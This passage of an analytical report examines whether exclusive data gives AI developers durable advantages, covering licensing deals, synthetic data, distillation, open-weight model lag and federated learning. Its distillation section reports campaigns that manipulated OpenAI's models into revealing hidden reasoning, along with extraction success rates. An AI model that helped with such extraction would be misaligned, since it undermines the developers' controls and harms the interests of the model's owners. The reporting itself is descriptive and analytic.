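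The article's main evidence is the rise of OpenAI. When ChatGPT appeared in 2022, Google and Meta had far more data than OpenAI, and Meta arguably had the world's largest collection of real chats. Yet in April 2023 ChatGPT had 206.7 million unique visitors and Google's Bard had 19.5 million. This counts strongly against the idea that a large pool of data from one market guarantees success in a related one.

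According to the article, Google's entry had little effect on ChatGPT's position at the time, but Gemini, Google's current assistant, has since become a strong second. Google may have caught up through its data, its computing power, its researchers or its ability to put Gemini in front of billions of people. We can't tell from market shares how much each contributed, but they do show that ChatGPT's head start in collecting conversations was not enough to keep Google out.

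Within-user learning may matter more for how long people stay. An assistant that remembers someone's projects and preferences becomes harder to leave, even if those memories never improve the model for anyone else. This protects a leader less while the market is growing, because new users have no stored memories to lose. Sessions across the six services in Graphite's comparison rose 37 percent in the year to September 2026, though existing users may account for much of that. Once growth slows, services will compete more for people who already have a long history with one assistant.

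A developer could adapt the Cliqz experiment to measure how much users' data improve an assistant. It could train three versions of a model, using none, a fifth and all of its conversation logs, then have people compare the answers without knowing which version produced them. A coding tool could do the same with its records of which suggestions programmers kept. If the gains levelled off at a fifth of the logs, a much smaller rival could match them with data from its own users. If they were still rising at the full amount, ChatGPT's lead in sessions would be a more serious obstacle to rivals.

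## How far frontier models rest on data that rivals cannot get

Conversation logs are only one kind of data used to train frontier models. Claim 4 in the chain, that rivals cannot obtain equivalent data, is much more plausible for some kinds than for others. Developers of closed models rarely disclose their training data, so most of what outsiders know comes from licensing deals, lawsuits and the technical reports of open-weight developers.

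### Who can get each kind of data

In the table, the prices for text and expert work come from the list of deals that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas compiled.

| Kind of data | Main use | Size or price | Can a rival get it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web text | Pretraining | 36 trillion tokens for Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025), including some other text | Yes, except from sites that block crawlers |
| Licensed archives | Pretraining and current information | Google pays Reddit about $60 million a year; Amazon pays the New York Times $20–25 million | Usually, for a fee |
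| Books | Pretraining | Microsoft pays HarperCollins $5,000 per title | Yes, by licensing them or buying and scanning them |
| Expert work | Post-training | Mercor, one supplier, earns about $450 million a year | Similar work, for a fee |
| Tasks and simulated environments | Reinforcement learning | Anthropic reportedly considered spending over $1 billion in a year | Similar ones, for a fee |
| Users' interactions | Post-training | The coding tool Cursor handled over 400 million requests a day in 2025 | Only by attracting users |

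Most of the licensing deals are open to any buyer with money. Of the 24 deals on the list, Oderinwale and Kazlauskas mark only three as exclusive, and two of those are purchases of a company or a large stake in one. The third is OpenAI's agreement with News Corp, worth more than $250 million over five years. That agreement and the deals with Reddit, the New York Times and the magazine publisher Dotdash Meredith together cost about $150 million a year. A university could not afford that, but a company that spends billions on computing power could.

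Some deals also tie the seller to the buyer. News Corp takes part of its payment as credits for OpenAI's services, which Oderinwale and Kazlauskas expect to make it harder for the publisher to switch. Reddit sold both OpenAI and Google access to its data, but according to *Layered Data, Layered Power* (Radsch, 2026), the deals also committed it to using Google's cloud tools and made OpenAI an advertising partner.

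Books give a model long, carefully edited text. Anthropic bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. A rival can buy the same second-hand books. In June 2025 a US federal judge ruled that the scanning and the training were fair use, an exception to copyright, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 500,000 books. Licensing that many at HarperCollins's price of $5,000 a book would have cost $2.5 billion. If an average book has 100,000 tokens, 500,000 books total 50 billion tokens, about 0.14 percent of what Qwen3 trained on. That volume is trivial, so developers must value books for their quality.

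More money now seems to go into creating data than into licensing existing text. Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists to write and grade answers, earns about three times as much as the four text deals cost. This kind of data is hard to monopolize, because a laboratory that keeps the answers it has paid for cannot stop other experts from writing similar ones for someone else. In 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a large data-labelling company. Google and OpenAI reportedly cut back their work with Scale afterwards, but they could turn to Mercor and others.

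The same is probably true of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. The tasks often take place in a simulated environment, such as a copy of an office program with an automatic grader. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. There is little public evidence on how many contracts for these environments are exclusive.

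Data from users' interactions best supports claim 4, because it stays inside a company's own products. Radsch, who works at the Open Markets Institute, an advocacy group opposed to corporate concentration, notes that Google has 15 products with more than 500 million users each. Google also trains its models on YouTube videos while telling other companies that doing so breaks YouTube's terms of service.

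Cursor, which suggests code as programmers type, has published one of the few measurements of how much these data can improve a model. It frequently retrains its model on which suggestions programmers accept. In September 2025 it reported that a model trained this way made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28 percent higher acceptance rate. That is a substantial gain, but Cursor did not report how well the method would have worked with a tenth of the requests. Cursor was also a young company that got its data by offering a service, much as Google did with its telephone directory.

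The AI researcher Nathan Lambert suggests in *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) that closed laboratories could pull ahead of open-weight developers by training directly on user feedback. People can run an open-weight model on their own computers, so its developer sees only part of how they use it.

### How much public text is left

In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They counted only text good enough for training and allowed for models training on it several times. At the growth rate mentioned earlier, the central estimate would now be almost 320 trillion.

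Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on more than 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and Alibaba used 36 trillion for Qwen3 a year later. Qwen3's total is about 12 percent of the central estimate of the stock but more than a third of the lowest estimate. The largest closed models may have used considerably more. Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to use up the stock between 2026 and 2032.

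A shortage could favour owners of private data in two ways. First, once every developer has trained on the same public text, private text is one of the few inputs that can still set them apart. Second, websites are closing their text to AI crawlers, while developers that copied it earlier still have it. Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that, within about a year, websites had fully barred AI crawlers from around 5 percent of the text in a widely used web dataset, and from more than a quarter of the text from its most important sources.

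However, more text of the same kind improves a model very little at this scale. Suppose two developers each have 36 trillion public tokens and one adds 4 trillion private ones. Under the corrected Chinchilla law, the addition removes 3.8 percent of the data-dependent error but lowers the total loss by less than 0.001. This is a rough extrapolation, because 36 trillion tokens is about 70 times the largest dataset used to fit that law. But it suggests that a private archive gives a real advantage only if it covers something the public web does not, such as patient records or the steps people take to do their jobs.

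Even unusual data are not always exclusive. The health-data company Tempus sold access to anonymized patient and genomic records for $200 million over three years, and Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list the deal as non-exclusive. Developers can also get more from the text they have by training on it repeatedly and using better training methods, as described earlier, or replace some of it with model-generated text.

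### Synthetic data

Synthetic data are training examples that a model generates. A developer with enough computing power can produce them in any quantity. RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* traces how fast the public collections for post-training have grown:

| Collection | Prompts | Tokens | Tokens per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Alpaca (2023) | 52,000 | about 10 million | about 190 |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | about 1 million | about 500 million | about 500 |
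| OpenThoughts 3 (2025) | 1.2 million | about 10 billion | about 8,300 |

Since 2024 almost all the growth has come from longer answers. OpenThoughts 3 contains step-by-step reasoning written by a model, in more detail than most people would write down.

Synthetic data work best when a computer can check the answers. Suppose a model solves a type of mathematics problem one time in ten. If it makes 20 independent attempts at each problem, it will solve 88 percent of them at least once. The developer discards the wrong answers and trains the model on the right ones, which makes it more likely to succeed at the first attempt. Although the model wrote all of this training data, the checker added new information by showing which attempts were correct. Developers can use the same method with programs that pass tests and proofs that a proof checker accepts.

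In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a model can get better at mathematics without human-written solutions to imitate. It trained the model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model's success rate on the AIME, a competition for strong secondary-school mathematicians, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent.

Without a check, a model that trains on its own output can get worse. The hospital from earlier, for example, had 1,000 records, and its estimate of how often a side effect occurs was typically off by 1.3 percentage points. Suppose it generates 1,000 artificial records from that estimate, discards the real ones and estimates again from the artificial ones. The second estimate contains the error of the first plus a new random error of about the same size. The variances add, so after ten rounds the typical error is √10 times as large,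 or 4.0 points.

If the hospital keeps all its earlier records, real and artificial, the damage is limited. The batch added in round k makes up only 1/k of the records, so it adds only 1/k² as much variance as the first batch. After ten rounds the variance has grown by a factor of

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/100 = 1.55

and the typical error is 1.6 points. It can never exceed about 1.6 points, because the sum levels off at 1.64. But it never falls below the original 1.3 either, since artificial records contain nothing about patients that the real ones did not.

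In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly trained language models on the output of earlier ones, and the models gradually lost rare content and began to produce nonsense. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same year that they could prevent this collapse by adding synthetic text to the original data instead of replacing that data.

Synthetic data therefore weaken the position of data owners most in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. They help less with legal advice or a doctor's bedside manner, where someone still has to judge the answers. They also favor companies with a lot of computing power, which is expensive and therefore a separate barrier to entry.

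### Distillation

Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). In the original technique, the student learned to match all the probabilities the teacher assigned to possible answers. Customers of closed models generally cannot see those probabilities, so Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the current practice as a form of synthetic data, in which a follower collects a stronger model's answers and trains its own model to reproduce them.

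Training on the replies of a leader's model threatens exclusivity more than ordinary synthetic data does. The leader may spend years collecting expert answers and user feedback that no rival can see, but its model's replies reflect what the model learned from them, so a follower can get part of the benefit for the price of a subscription.

The most detailed public allegations come from a joint advisory by three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026). They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from US models over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly used resellers called "transfer stations" to get around regional blocks and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers to save money.

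A few billion tokens are negligible in pretraining. Even ten billion would be less than 0.03 percent of Qwen3's pretraining data. But ten billion tokens would equal the whole OpenThoughts 3 dataset, so extraction on this scale could supply a large part of a model's post-training data.

The agencies also call distillation the core of these companies' strategy, but the number of tokens is not enough to show that. Their account also contains at least one timing error. They write that DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025.

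US developers prohibit this use of their models and have begun to enforce the ban more aggressively. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation, begun in early July 2026, whose operators manipulated the company's models into repeating their hidden reasoning, the step-by-step working that customers normally see only in summary. OpenAI linked part of the operation to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence for the link, as Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*.

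OpenAI followed in November with *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which sets out its defences. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) reports that OpenAI was closing thousands, and sometimes tens of thousands, of coordinated accounts a week. It also describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained some copies of a student model on a teacher model's full reasoning, which is normally hidden, and others on only the summaries and final answers that customers see. The copies trained on the full reasoning generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests.

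In OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract a model's reasoning succeeded 54.0 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra, released in September, but only 0.2 percent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026). OpenAI used its own AI models to carry out the attacks, and determined outsiders may find other methods. Any paying customer can also still get ordinary answers. The security agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, but honest customers who were wrongly suspected would then get a worse product.

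Labs behind the frontier can increasingly get training data from open-weight models instead of closed ones. For example, Sequoia Capital, an investment firm, reports that the US lab Thinking Machines pretrained its Inkling model independently but began post-training with synthetic data from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, expects strong open-weight models to remove the need for answers from Claude or GPT. If Moonshot did train on the outputs of US models, Kimi now offers some of those models' abilities, and OpenAI and Anthropic cannot restrict access to it.

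Tighter defences may therefore slow followers without stopping them. Interconnected, a blog on technology and China, predicts that losing access would set Chinese companies back only temporarily, because they would build their own industry for paid training data. It also predicts that independent laboratories would suffer most, since large firms such as ByteDance and Xiaomi have plenty of data from their own products.

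### What the lag of open-weight models shows

Early experience suggests that frontier models do not depend on data that nobody else can get, since such dependence should prevent followers from matching them, or at least make them take longer each time. Korinek and Vipra report that OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead in September 2023, but that 16 laboratories had surpassed the original version by November 2024. One of them, xAI, reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, although its close relationship with the social network X gave it an advantage.

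The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones gives a more current test. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures it by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests. On December 3, 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368.

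Other measurements give longer lags. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Barry wrote for Epoch AI in October 2026, covers only cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares results on 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with private ones.

| What the lag covers | Lag |
|---|---|
| General capability, October 2025 (Epoch AI) | 3 months on average |
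| General capability, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months on average |
| General capability, December 2026 (Raschka) | 3 months |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 (Barry) | 6–7 months |
| Nine public benchmarks (LessWrong) | 4–6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks (LessWrong) | 8–10 months |

Open-weight models lag further on private benchmarks, which suggests that their developers tune them to well-known tests or that the test questions leak into their training data. The headline figure of three months therefore probably understates the lag. Still, no estimate exceeds a year, and the estimates for general capability show no clear increase since late 2025.

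The measured lag also depends on whether the comparison starts from the open model or the closed one. Raschka's method starts from an open model and looks back to the first closed model that reached its score. By this method, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind GPT-4o when it came out in July 2024, but GPT-4o may have scored much higher. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, started from GPT-4o and found that the first open-weight model to match it was DeepSeek V3, about seven months after GPT-4o's release. A buyer who wants the abilities of today's best closed model may likewise have to wait longer than 93 days for an open model that has them.

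Both sides have models before they release them. Raschka notes that closed laboratories may have reached these scores earlier in private. If the leader finished an equivalent of Claude Fable 5.1 three months before releasing it, the true lag would be about six months. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, but customers could use the model from October 23, only 52 days after Claude Fable 5.1 came out (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The leaders' unreleased models matter more for the question of power, because they may be the most capable systems in existence.

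Distillation is a more serious problem for the test. The US agencies allege that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. If so, a short lag shows that followers can learn from the leader's model, but gives little evidence of whether they could have built an equal one from their own data. Such a follower might stay three months behind indefinitely, then fall further behind if the leader stopped selling access.

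佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, offers Kimi K3.1 Pro as a counterexample because it improved after US companies had strengthened their defences. Moonshot attributed the earlier K3's gains to its own architecture. Neither point is conclusive. Moonshot could have collected outputs before the defences tightened, and OpenAI did not report the fall to 0.2 percent until almost a month after K3.1 Pro appeared.

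The lag also reflects differences in computing power and staff, so it can make data look more important than it is. Epoch AI observes that many of the most notable innovations came from the laboratories with the most computing power, and that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs. By its rough estimates, training GPT-5 took about 11 times as much computation as training Kimi K2.5, which scored slightly lower almost six months later. Grok 4 took about 86 times as much as Kimi K2.5 and scored slightly below it. Evidently a follower can save much computing power by starting later, whether through better published methods, distillation or both.

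Amazon has far more customer data and computing power than Moonshot. Amazon's Ergo is the best US open-weight model, yet in December it was 177 days behind the closed frontier, almost twice as far as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon may have kept a better model for itself, and may have avoided distillation that Moonshot was willing to use. But its data about shoppers did not put it ahead of a much smaller company in general-purpose AI.

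## Federated learning and how close it comes to a central pool

Hospitals and drug companies hold records that AI developers can't copy from the web, but each has only a small share of the total. Whether claim 5 in the chain holds depends on how good a model they can train together without pooling those records.

The standard method of federated learning is federated averaging, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google described in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They designed it for smartphones, which hold text and photos that are useful for training but often too private or too large to upload.

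### One round of federated averaging

Training proceeds in rounds, each with four steps:

1. The coordinator sends the current model to the holders, or to a random selection of them.
2. Each holder trains the model on its own records for a while.
3. Each holder returns its changed parameters but keeps its records.
4. The coordinator averages the returned models, and the next round starts from the average.

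Holders with more records count for more in the average:

new model = (n₁/n) × w₁ + (n₂/n) × w₂ + … + (n_K/n) × w_K

Here w₁ is the model the first holder returns, n₁ is the number of records that holder has, K is the number of holders, and n is the total number of records across all holders.

Suppose two clinics want to predict how much a drug lowers blood pressure. Their model has a single parameter, w, the drop per unit of the drug. Clinic A has 300 patients who took one unit each, and their blood pressure fell by 4 points. Clinic B has 100 patients who took three units each, and theirs fell by 24 points, or 8 per unit. A central computer that fitted the model to all 400 records by least squares would get w = 7.

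In each training step, a clinic multiplies the model's remaining error by the dose and moves w by a tenth of the result. Starting from w = 0, clinic A moves to 0.1 × 1 × 4 = 0.4 and clinic B to 0.1 × 3 × 24 = 7.2. The coordinator then computes

(300/400) × 0.4 + (100/400) × 7.2 = 2.1

The second round starts at 2.1 and ends at 3.57, and later rounds approach 7. A central computer taking the same steps with all 400 records would produce the same values. When holders use all their records and average after every step, federated training is the same calculation as central training, divided among the holders.

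### Why the result can fall short

Averaging after every training step requires a great many rounds of communication. McMahan and colleagues expected phones to upload at 1 megabyte per second or less and to join only a few rounds a day. They therefore let each phone take many training steps between rounds, which cut the number of rounds needed by a factor of 10 to 100 in their experiments.

The extra steps cause trouble when holders' data differ, because each local model drifts toward the answer that suits its own holder. In the clinic example, the final value of w depends on how many steps the clinics take before each averaging:

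| Local steps per round | Where w settles |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 5.8 |
| 20 | 5.1 |
| Until local training is complete | 5.0 |

In the last row, clinic A always returns 4 and clinic B always returns 8, so further rounds change nothing. Central training gives clinic B's patients more influence because their larger doses reveal more about the effect per unit. The coordinator weights the clinics only by their number of patients. If both clinics' patients had responded equally to each unit, the extra steps would have done no harm.

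Drift can be severe in artificial tests. Sheller, Edwards and colleagues (2020), in *Federated learning in medicine*, describe an image experiment by Zhao and colleagues in which accuracy fell by up to 55 percent when the researchers divided the pictures among holders by category. Real hospitals' data also differ, but rarely so completely.

Unequal hardware can also make local models inconsistent. AI Sweden's *Next-Generation Infrastructure for Foundation Models* describes a project with the drug company AstraZeneca to train a model that finds passages in medicine leaflets. Such a model learns by picking the right passage out of a batch, so a holder with more memory can use larger batches, which make the task harder. Averaging then combines models that were trained on tasks of different difficulty. The holders must also wait for the slowest one in every round.

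Nobody in a federation can inspect or clean the whole dataset, which makes it difficult even to test a model fairly. Drug researchers want to keep near-identical molecules from appearing in both the training and test data, since that would make a model look better than it is. But *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning* explains that companies in a federation cannot compute how similar all their molecules are to each other's, because the similarities are trade secrets.

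Finally, a federation may need more computing power. *Scaling Law Analysis in Federated Learning* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a theory in which, for a fixed total amount of computation, spreading the data over more holders lowers the best performance a model can reach and reduces the best model size. The theory concerns a mathematical limit on error and rests on several simplifying assumptions, so it is better evidence that a penalty exists than of its size.

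### Corrections and what they recover

The simplest way to correct drift is to average more often. Companies with fast connections can do this, and the ten drug companies in the MELLODDY project combined their updates after every training step, according to *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2023). This matches the first row of the clinic table, where drift disappears.

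Other methods allow many local steps but restrain them. FedProx, which Li and colleagues published in 2020, adds a penalty for moving away from the shared model:

local error + (μ/2) × (distance from the shared model)²

If the clinics minimize half the average squared error and μ is 3, w settles at 6.0 even when they complete their local training in every round. This recovers half the gap between 5 and 7. A larger μ would recover more of the gap, but each round would make less progress.

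SCAFFOLD, which Karimireddy and colleagues published the same year, corrects the direction of each step. Every holder reports which way its own data push the shared model, the coordinator averages these directions, and each holder then adjusts its steps by the difference between its own direction and the average. With five local steps per round, the clinics reach 7.03 after one round and 7 soon afterwards. With 20 steps per round, the correction overshoots by more each time and w never settles.

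Such methods work less predictably on real data. In a 2021 comparison of four federated methods, including these two, Li, Diao and colleagues found that none was best in every case.

Federations can also reduce the differences between holders' data that cause drift. Zhao and colleagues gave every holder the same small set of examples, equal to 5 percent of the data, which raised accuracy by about 30 percent in one image test. This works only if somebody has data they are willing to share, and the shared set is effectively a small central pool.

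Averaging models works better when they share a starting point, too. McMahan and colleagues trained two small models on separate sets of 600 handwritten digits. The average of the two was far worse than either model when they started from different random parameters, but clearly better than both when they started from the same parameters. Federated averaging gives everyone the same starting point in each round, and many medical federations go further by starting from a model already trained on public data.

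Sometimes the holders need different models. In the clinic example, w = 7 minimizes the total error but fits neither clinic's patients, whose true values are 4 and 8. In such cases, each holder can keep part of the model to itself or finish training the shared model on its own records. A federation that does this may serve its members better than a single central model would, though the owner of a central pool could also customize its model for each site.

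### A test with three arms

To find out how much a federation achieves, researchers need to train three kinds of model on the same records and test them on the same cases: one on each holder's data alone, one by federation and one on the central pool. They can then calculate the share of the pooling gain that the federation captures:

share captured = (federation − holder alone) / (central pool − holder alone)

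Sheller and colleagues did this for outlining brain tumours on MRI scans. They took a public collection of scans from ten institutions and split it back up by institution. The table shows average Dice scores, which measure how much the model's outline overlaps with an expert's, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match). The two right-hand columns are calculated from those scores.

| Test scans | Institution alone | Federation | Central pool | Share captured, average institution | Share captured, largest institution |
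|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public collection | 0.732 | 0.858 | 0.863 | 96% | 86% |
| Washington University | 0.666 | 0.771 | 0.782 | 91% | 78% |
| MD Anderson Cancer Center | 0.705 | 0.820 | 0.828 | 93% | 85% |

The researchers report that the federation reached 99 percent of the quality of the central pool. That sounds better than it is, because the average institution alone already reached 85 percent on the first set of scans. The federation still does very well on a stricter measure, the share of the gain from pooling that it captures. The remaining gap on the first set, 0.005, is within the normal variation between training runs.

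The largest institution had less to gain from either arrangement. Its own model scored 0.826 on the first set of scans, so the central pool added only 0.037, and the federation achieved a smaller share of that gain. On held-out scans from the institutions' own patients, where local models do best, pooling raised scores by an average of 3.17 percent and the federation raised them by 2.63 percent, or 83 percent as much.

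The federation needed 2.26 times as many passes over the data as central training. This fits Chen and colleagues' conclusion that federated training achieves less with the same amount of computation, but here the extra passes closed nearly all of the gap with central training.

Sheller and colleagues also had the institutions take turns, each training the model and passing it on. After one pass through the institutions, the model scored 0.833 on the first set of scans, because later training had partly overwritten what it learned from the earlier institutions. Repeated passes raised the score to 0.855, but the model's quality fluctuated so much that the result depended on when training stopped.

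These were favourable conditions for a federation. The scans came from a research competition whose organizers had already put them into a standard format, and network failures or legal objections at a hospital could not interrupt the training. The lead researchers worked at Intel, which sells hardware for this kind of computing. The study shows that federated averaging itself loses little when the data are well prepared, but it does not measure how much a real federation loses.

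### Large federations in medicine and drug discovery

Real federations usually have no model trained on pooled data to compare against, because their members joined to avoid pooling their data. *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* (Pati, Baid and colleagues, 2022) is the largest brain-tumour study. *Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19* (Dayan, Roth and Zhong, 2021) describes EXAM, a model that predicts how much oxygen a patient will need. *MELLODDY* (2022) reports on ten drug companies that trained models to predict what molecules do in the body.

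| Federation | Holder alone | Federation | Central pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumours | Only the four largest sites | Yes | No |
| EXAM | Yes | Yes | No |
| MELLODDY | Yes | Yes | No |

Pati and colleagues describe a federation of 71 sites on six continents with 6,314 brain tumour patients. Only 49 of the sites trained the model on their own computers. Another 16 had supplied the 231 public cases that the researchers used to train a starting model. The researchers kept the last six sites, and a fifth of the cases from the others, for testing, which left about 4,600 patients' scans for training.

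The final model was 33 percent better than the starting model at outlining the part of the tumour that surgeons remove. For the whole tumour, the improvement was 23 percent according to the abstract but 16 percent according to the detailed results. The starting model was trained on 231 cases, so these comparisons are little guide to what a large hospital could do alone.

A more revealing comparison is with the four largest sites, which each trained the starting model further on their own scans. The researchers combined the four resulting models, and the federation's model was not significantly better than this combination. They still conclude that even large sites can benefit from collaboration, which this test does not establish. The test doesn't rule out a benefit either, because the four sites had the advantage of starting from the public model, and a combination of four models is stronger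 than one site's model.

On scans from outside the federation, the model trained on the full federation's data was not significantly better than an intermediate model trained on 2,471 cases from 35 sites. The intermediate model already differed from the experts by no more than they differ from each other, so there was little left to gain. A central pool might well have levelled off at the same point.

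Nobody in this federation could see all the data, so the researchers discovered only after training had ended that one site had outlined tumours incorrectly. With 46 cases, the site was too small to do obvious damage, but the researchers could not say how much better the model would have been without the site's errors. Every site also had to follow the same instructions for preparing scans, and security officers at the sites interviewed the organizers before letting them connect.

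**EXAM.** Twenty institutions trained EXAM on 16,148 cases for 200 rounds, each making one pass over its own data per round. Dayan and colleagues measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who needed a treatment above one who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

For predictions 24 hours ahead, models trained at a single institution averaged 0.795 on that institution's own patients and 0.667 across all the institutions' patients. The federated model averaged 0.920 on both measures. This gain is much larger than in the brain-tumour studies, probably mainly because many of the institutions had so little data. The supplementary information to *Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19* lists one institution with 2,994 cases and another with 24. If the smaller one sets aside a fifth of its cases for testing,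 it has only about five test cases, so the score on its own patients is unreliable.

To limit drift, Dayan and colleagues froze the part of the model that reads X-rays, which others had already trained, and used federated learning only for the rest. Central training might not have needed this restriction, so a comparison with a centrally trained model could have shown how much the restriction reduced performance. The chipmaker NVIDIA organized the study and supplied the software, so it had an interest in a good result.

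*Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample* (Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho, 2025) compared federated and local models for 17,022 patients in 21 Brazilian hospitals. Federation raised the average AUC by 0.060 for a neural network but by only 0.002 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. Substantial gains were concentrated in hospitals with fewer than 500 patients. So small data holders have the most to gain from federation, as the learning curve would suggest, but some could get much of the benefit by choosing a simpler model instead.

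The ten companies in MELLODDY had 2.6 billion data points from over 40,000 laboratory tests on more than 21 million molecules. Most of these tests were secret too, so the companies could not train one model to predict everything. According to *Paper comment* (2023), a blog post by a former colleague of the project's leader, they shared only the lower layers of the model, which turn a molecule's structure into a useful description. Each company kept its own upper layers, which use that description to predict the results of its tests.

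All ten companies' models improved slightly. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports that the federation closed about 4 percent of the gap between each company's own model and a perfect score for sorting molecules into active and inactive, and 2 percent for estimating how active they are. A model that scored 0.70 out of 1 on sorting would therefore reach about 0.712.

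The federation also let the models make confident predictions about a wider range of molecules. An interim report, *Conformal efficiency as a metric for comparative model assessment befitting federated learning* (2022), put the median gain at 5.5 percent, while *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* gives 12 percent. Most of the additional predictions were that a molecule would not work, according to *Paper comment*. Such predictions still save money when a company has a million candidates to sort through.

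Without a central arm to compare against, these small gains have at least three possible explanations. Each company already had about 2 million molecules on average, so more data may have had little to add. Some of the laboratory results may be too noisy for any model to predict. Sharing only the lower layers may also have lost much of the benefit of a central pool. The first explanation has some support, because *MELLODDY* reports that more data kept improving the models but with diminishing returns. However, *Gaps in AI-Driven Pharmacokinetic Property Prediction for Early Drug Development*, a review, notes that companies contributing large volumes of data benefited too.

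The gains were markedly larger for drug safety and for how the body absorbs and breaks down a drug. Those questions arise with almost every drug, so rivals can help each other answer them without revealing which diseases they are working on.

### Newer federations in industry

The drug industry is still forming federations, and *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* describes two. Eli Lilly's TuneLab gives other companies access to some of Lilly's models, and in return they let Lilly train those models on their data. FAITE, a five-company pilot, will test whether federated learning can help with antibodies and other biological drugs. Marti Head of Amgen, one of the five, says that companies often produce such data under different experimental conditions and in different formats, differences that cause drift.

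In 2025, another group, which includes AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson, began training OpenFold3, an open model that predicts protein structures, on structures the companies keep private. A useful test would need a fourth arm, a model trained only on public data, because public databases already contain many thousands of structures and gains from them could be mistaken for gains from federation.

The payments network Swift reported in September 2025 that, in fraud-detection trials with 13 banks, a federated model was twice as effective at spotting known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data. The comparison did not include a model trained on centrally pooled data, although the trial used 10 million artificial transactions, which the banks could have pooled without exposing any customer. Artificial transactions may also be more uniform than real ones, which would make federated training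 look easier than it is.

### When holders know different things about the same people

All these federations combine the same kinds of data about different patients, molecules or payments, which is called horizontal federated learning. Economies of scope require combining different facts about the same people, such as a hospital's blood tests, a pharmacy's prescription records and an employer's records of sick days. Federated learning on data split this way is called vertical federated learning.

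The holders first have to work out which people they have in common. Suppose a city has a million residents, and a hospital and a pharmacy each have records on 100,000 of them. If the two groups overlap only by chance, the holders share about 10,000 people and cannot use the other 90 percent of their records in the same way. They also need a way to match names without revealing to each other who else is in their records.

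Federated averaging cannot train the model, because the holders have parameters for different facts, which cannot be averaged. Suppose the model's risk score adds a part based on blood tests to a part based on prescriptions. The hospital can calculate the first part and the pharmacy the second, but neither can calculate the total's error alone. Each time training uses a patient's data, one holder must send its part to the other, which calculates the error and sends back a correction. A hundred passes over 10,000 patients would require a million such exchanges. Because these messages concern individual patients, they can reveal more than an averaged model does.

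The hospital and the pharmacy still depend on each other after training. The hospital needs the pharmacy's part of the score to assess a new patient, so either one can disable the model by withdrawing. In a horizontal federation, a hospital can take the finished model and leave.

The Dutch health study described earlier avoided these difficulties by linking its records inside the national statistics office, a central arrangement under public control. A company with several services can link its records even more easily, because users sign in to all of them with one account. Federated learning is therefore a much better substitute for a large collection of similar records than for one company's many kinds of data about the same person.

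## Training large language models on data that stay with their owners

The models that hospitals and drug companies have trained together are small compared with a large language model. Federated averaging can in principle train a large one too, but the holders have to send each other billions of numbers every round.

### Why ordinary training needs fast links

Developers usually train a language model on thousands of chips at once. In data-parallel training, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and a different slice of the text. At every step, each group calculates how the parameters should change to fit its slice (the gradient). The groups then average their gradients and make the same change to every copy, so the copies stay identical.

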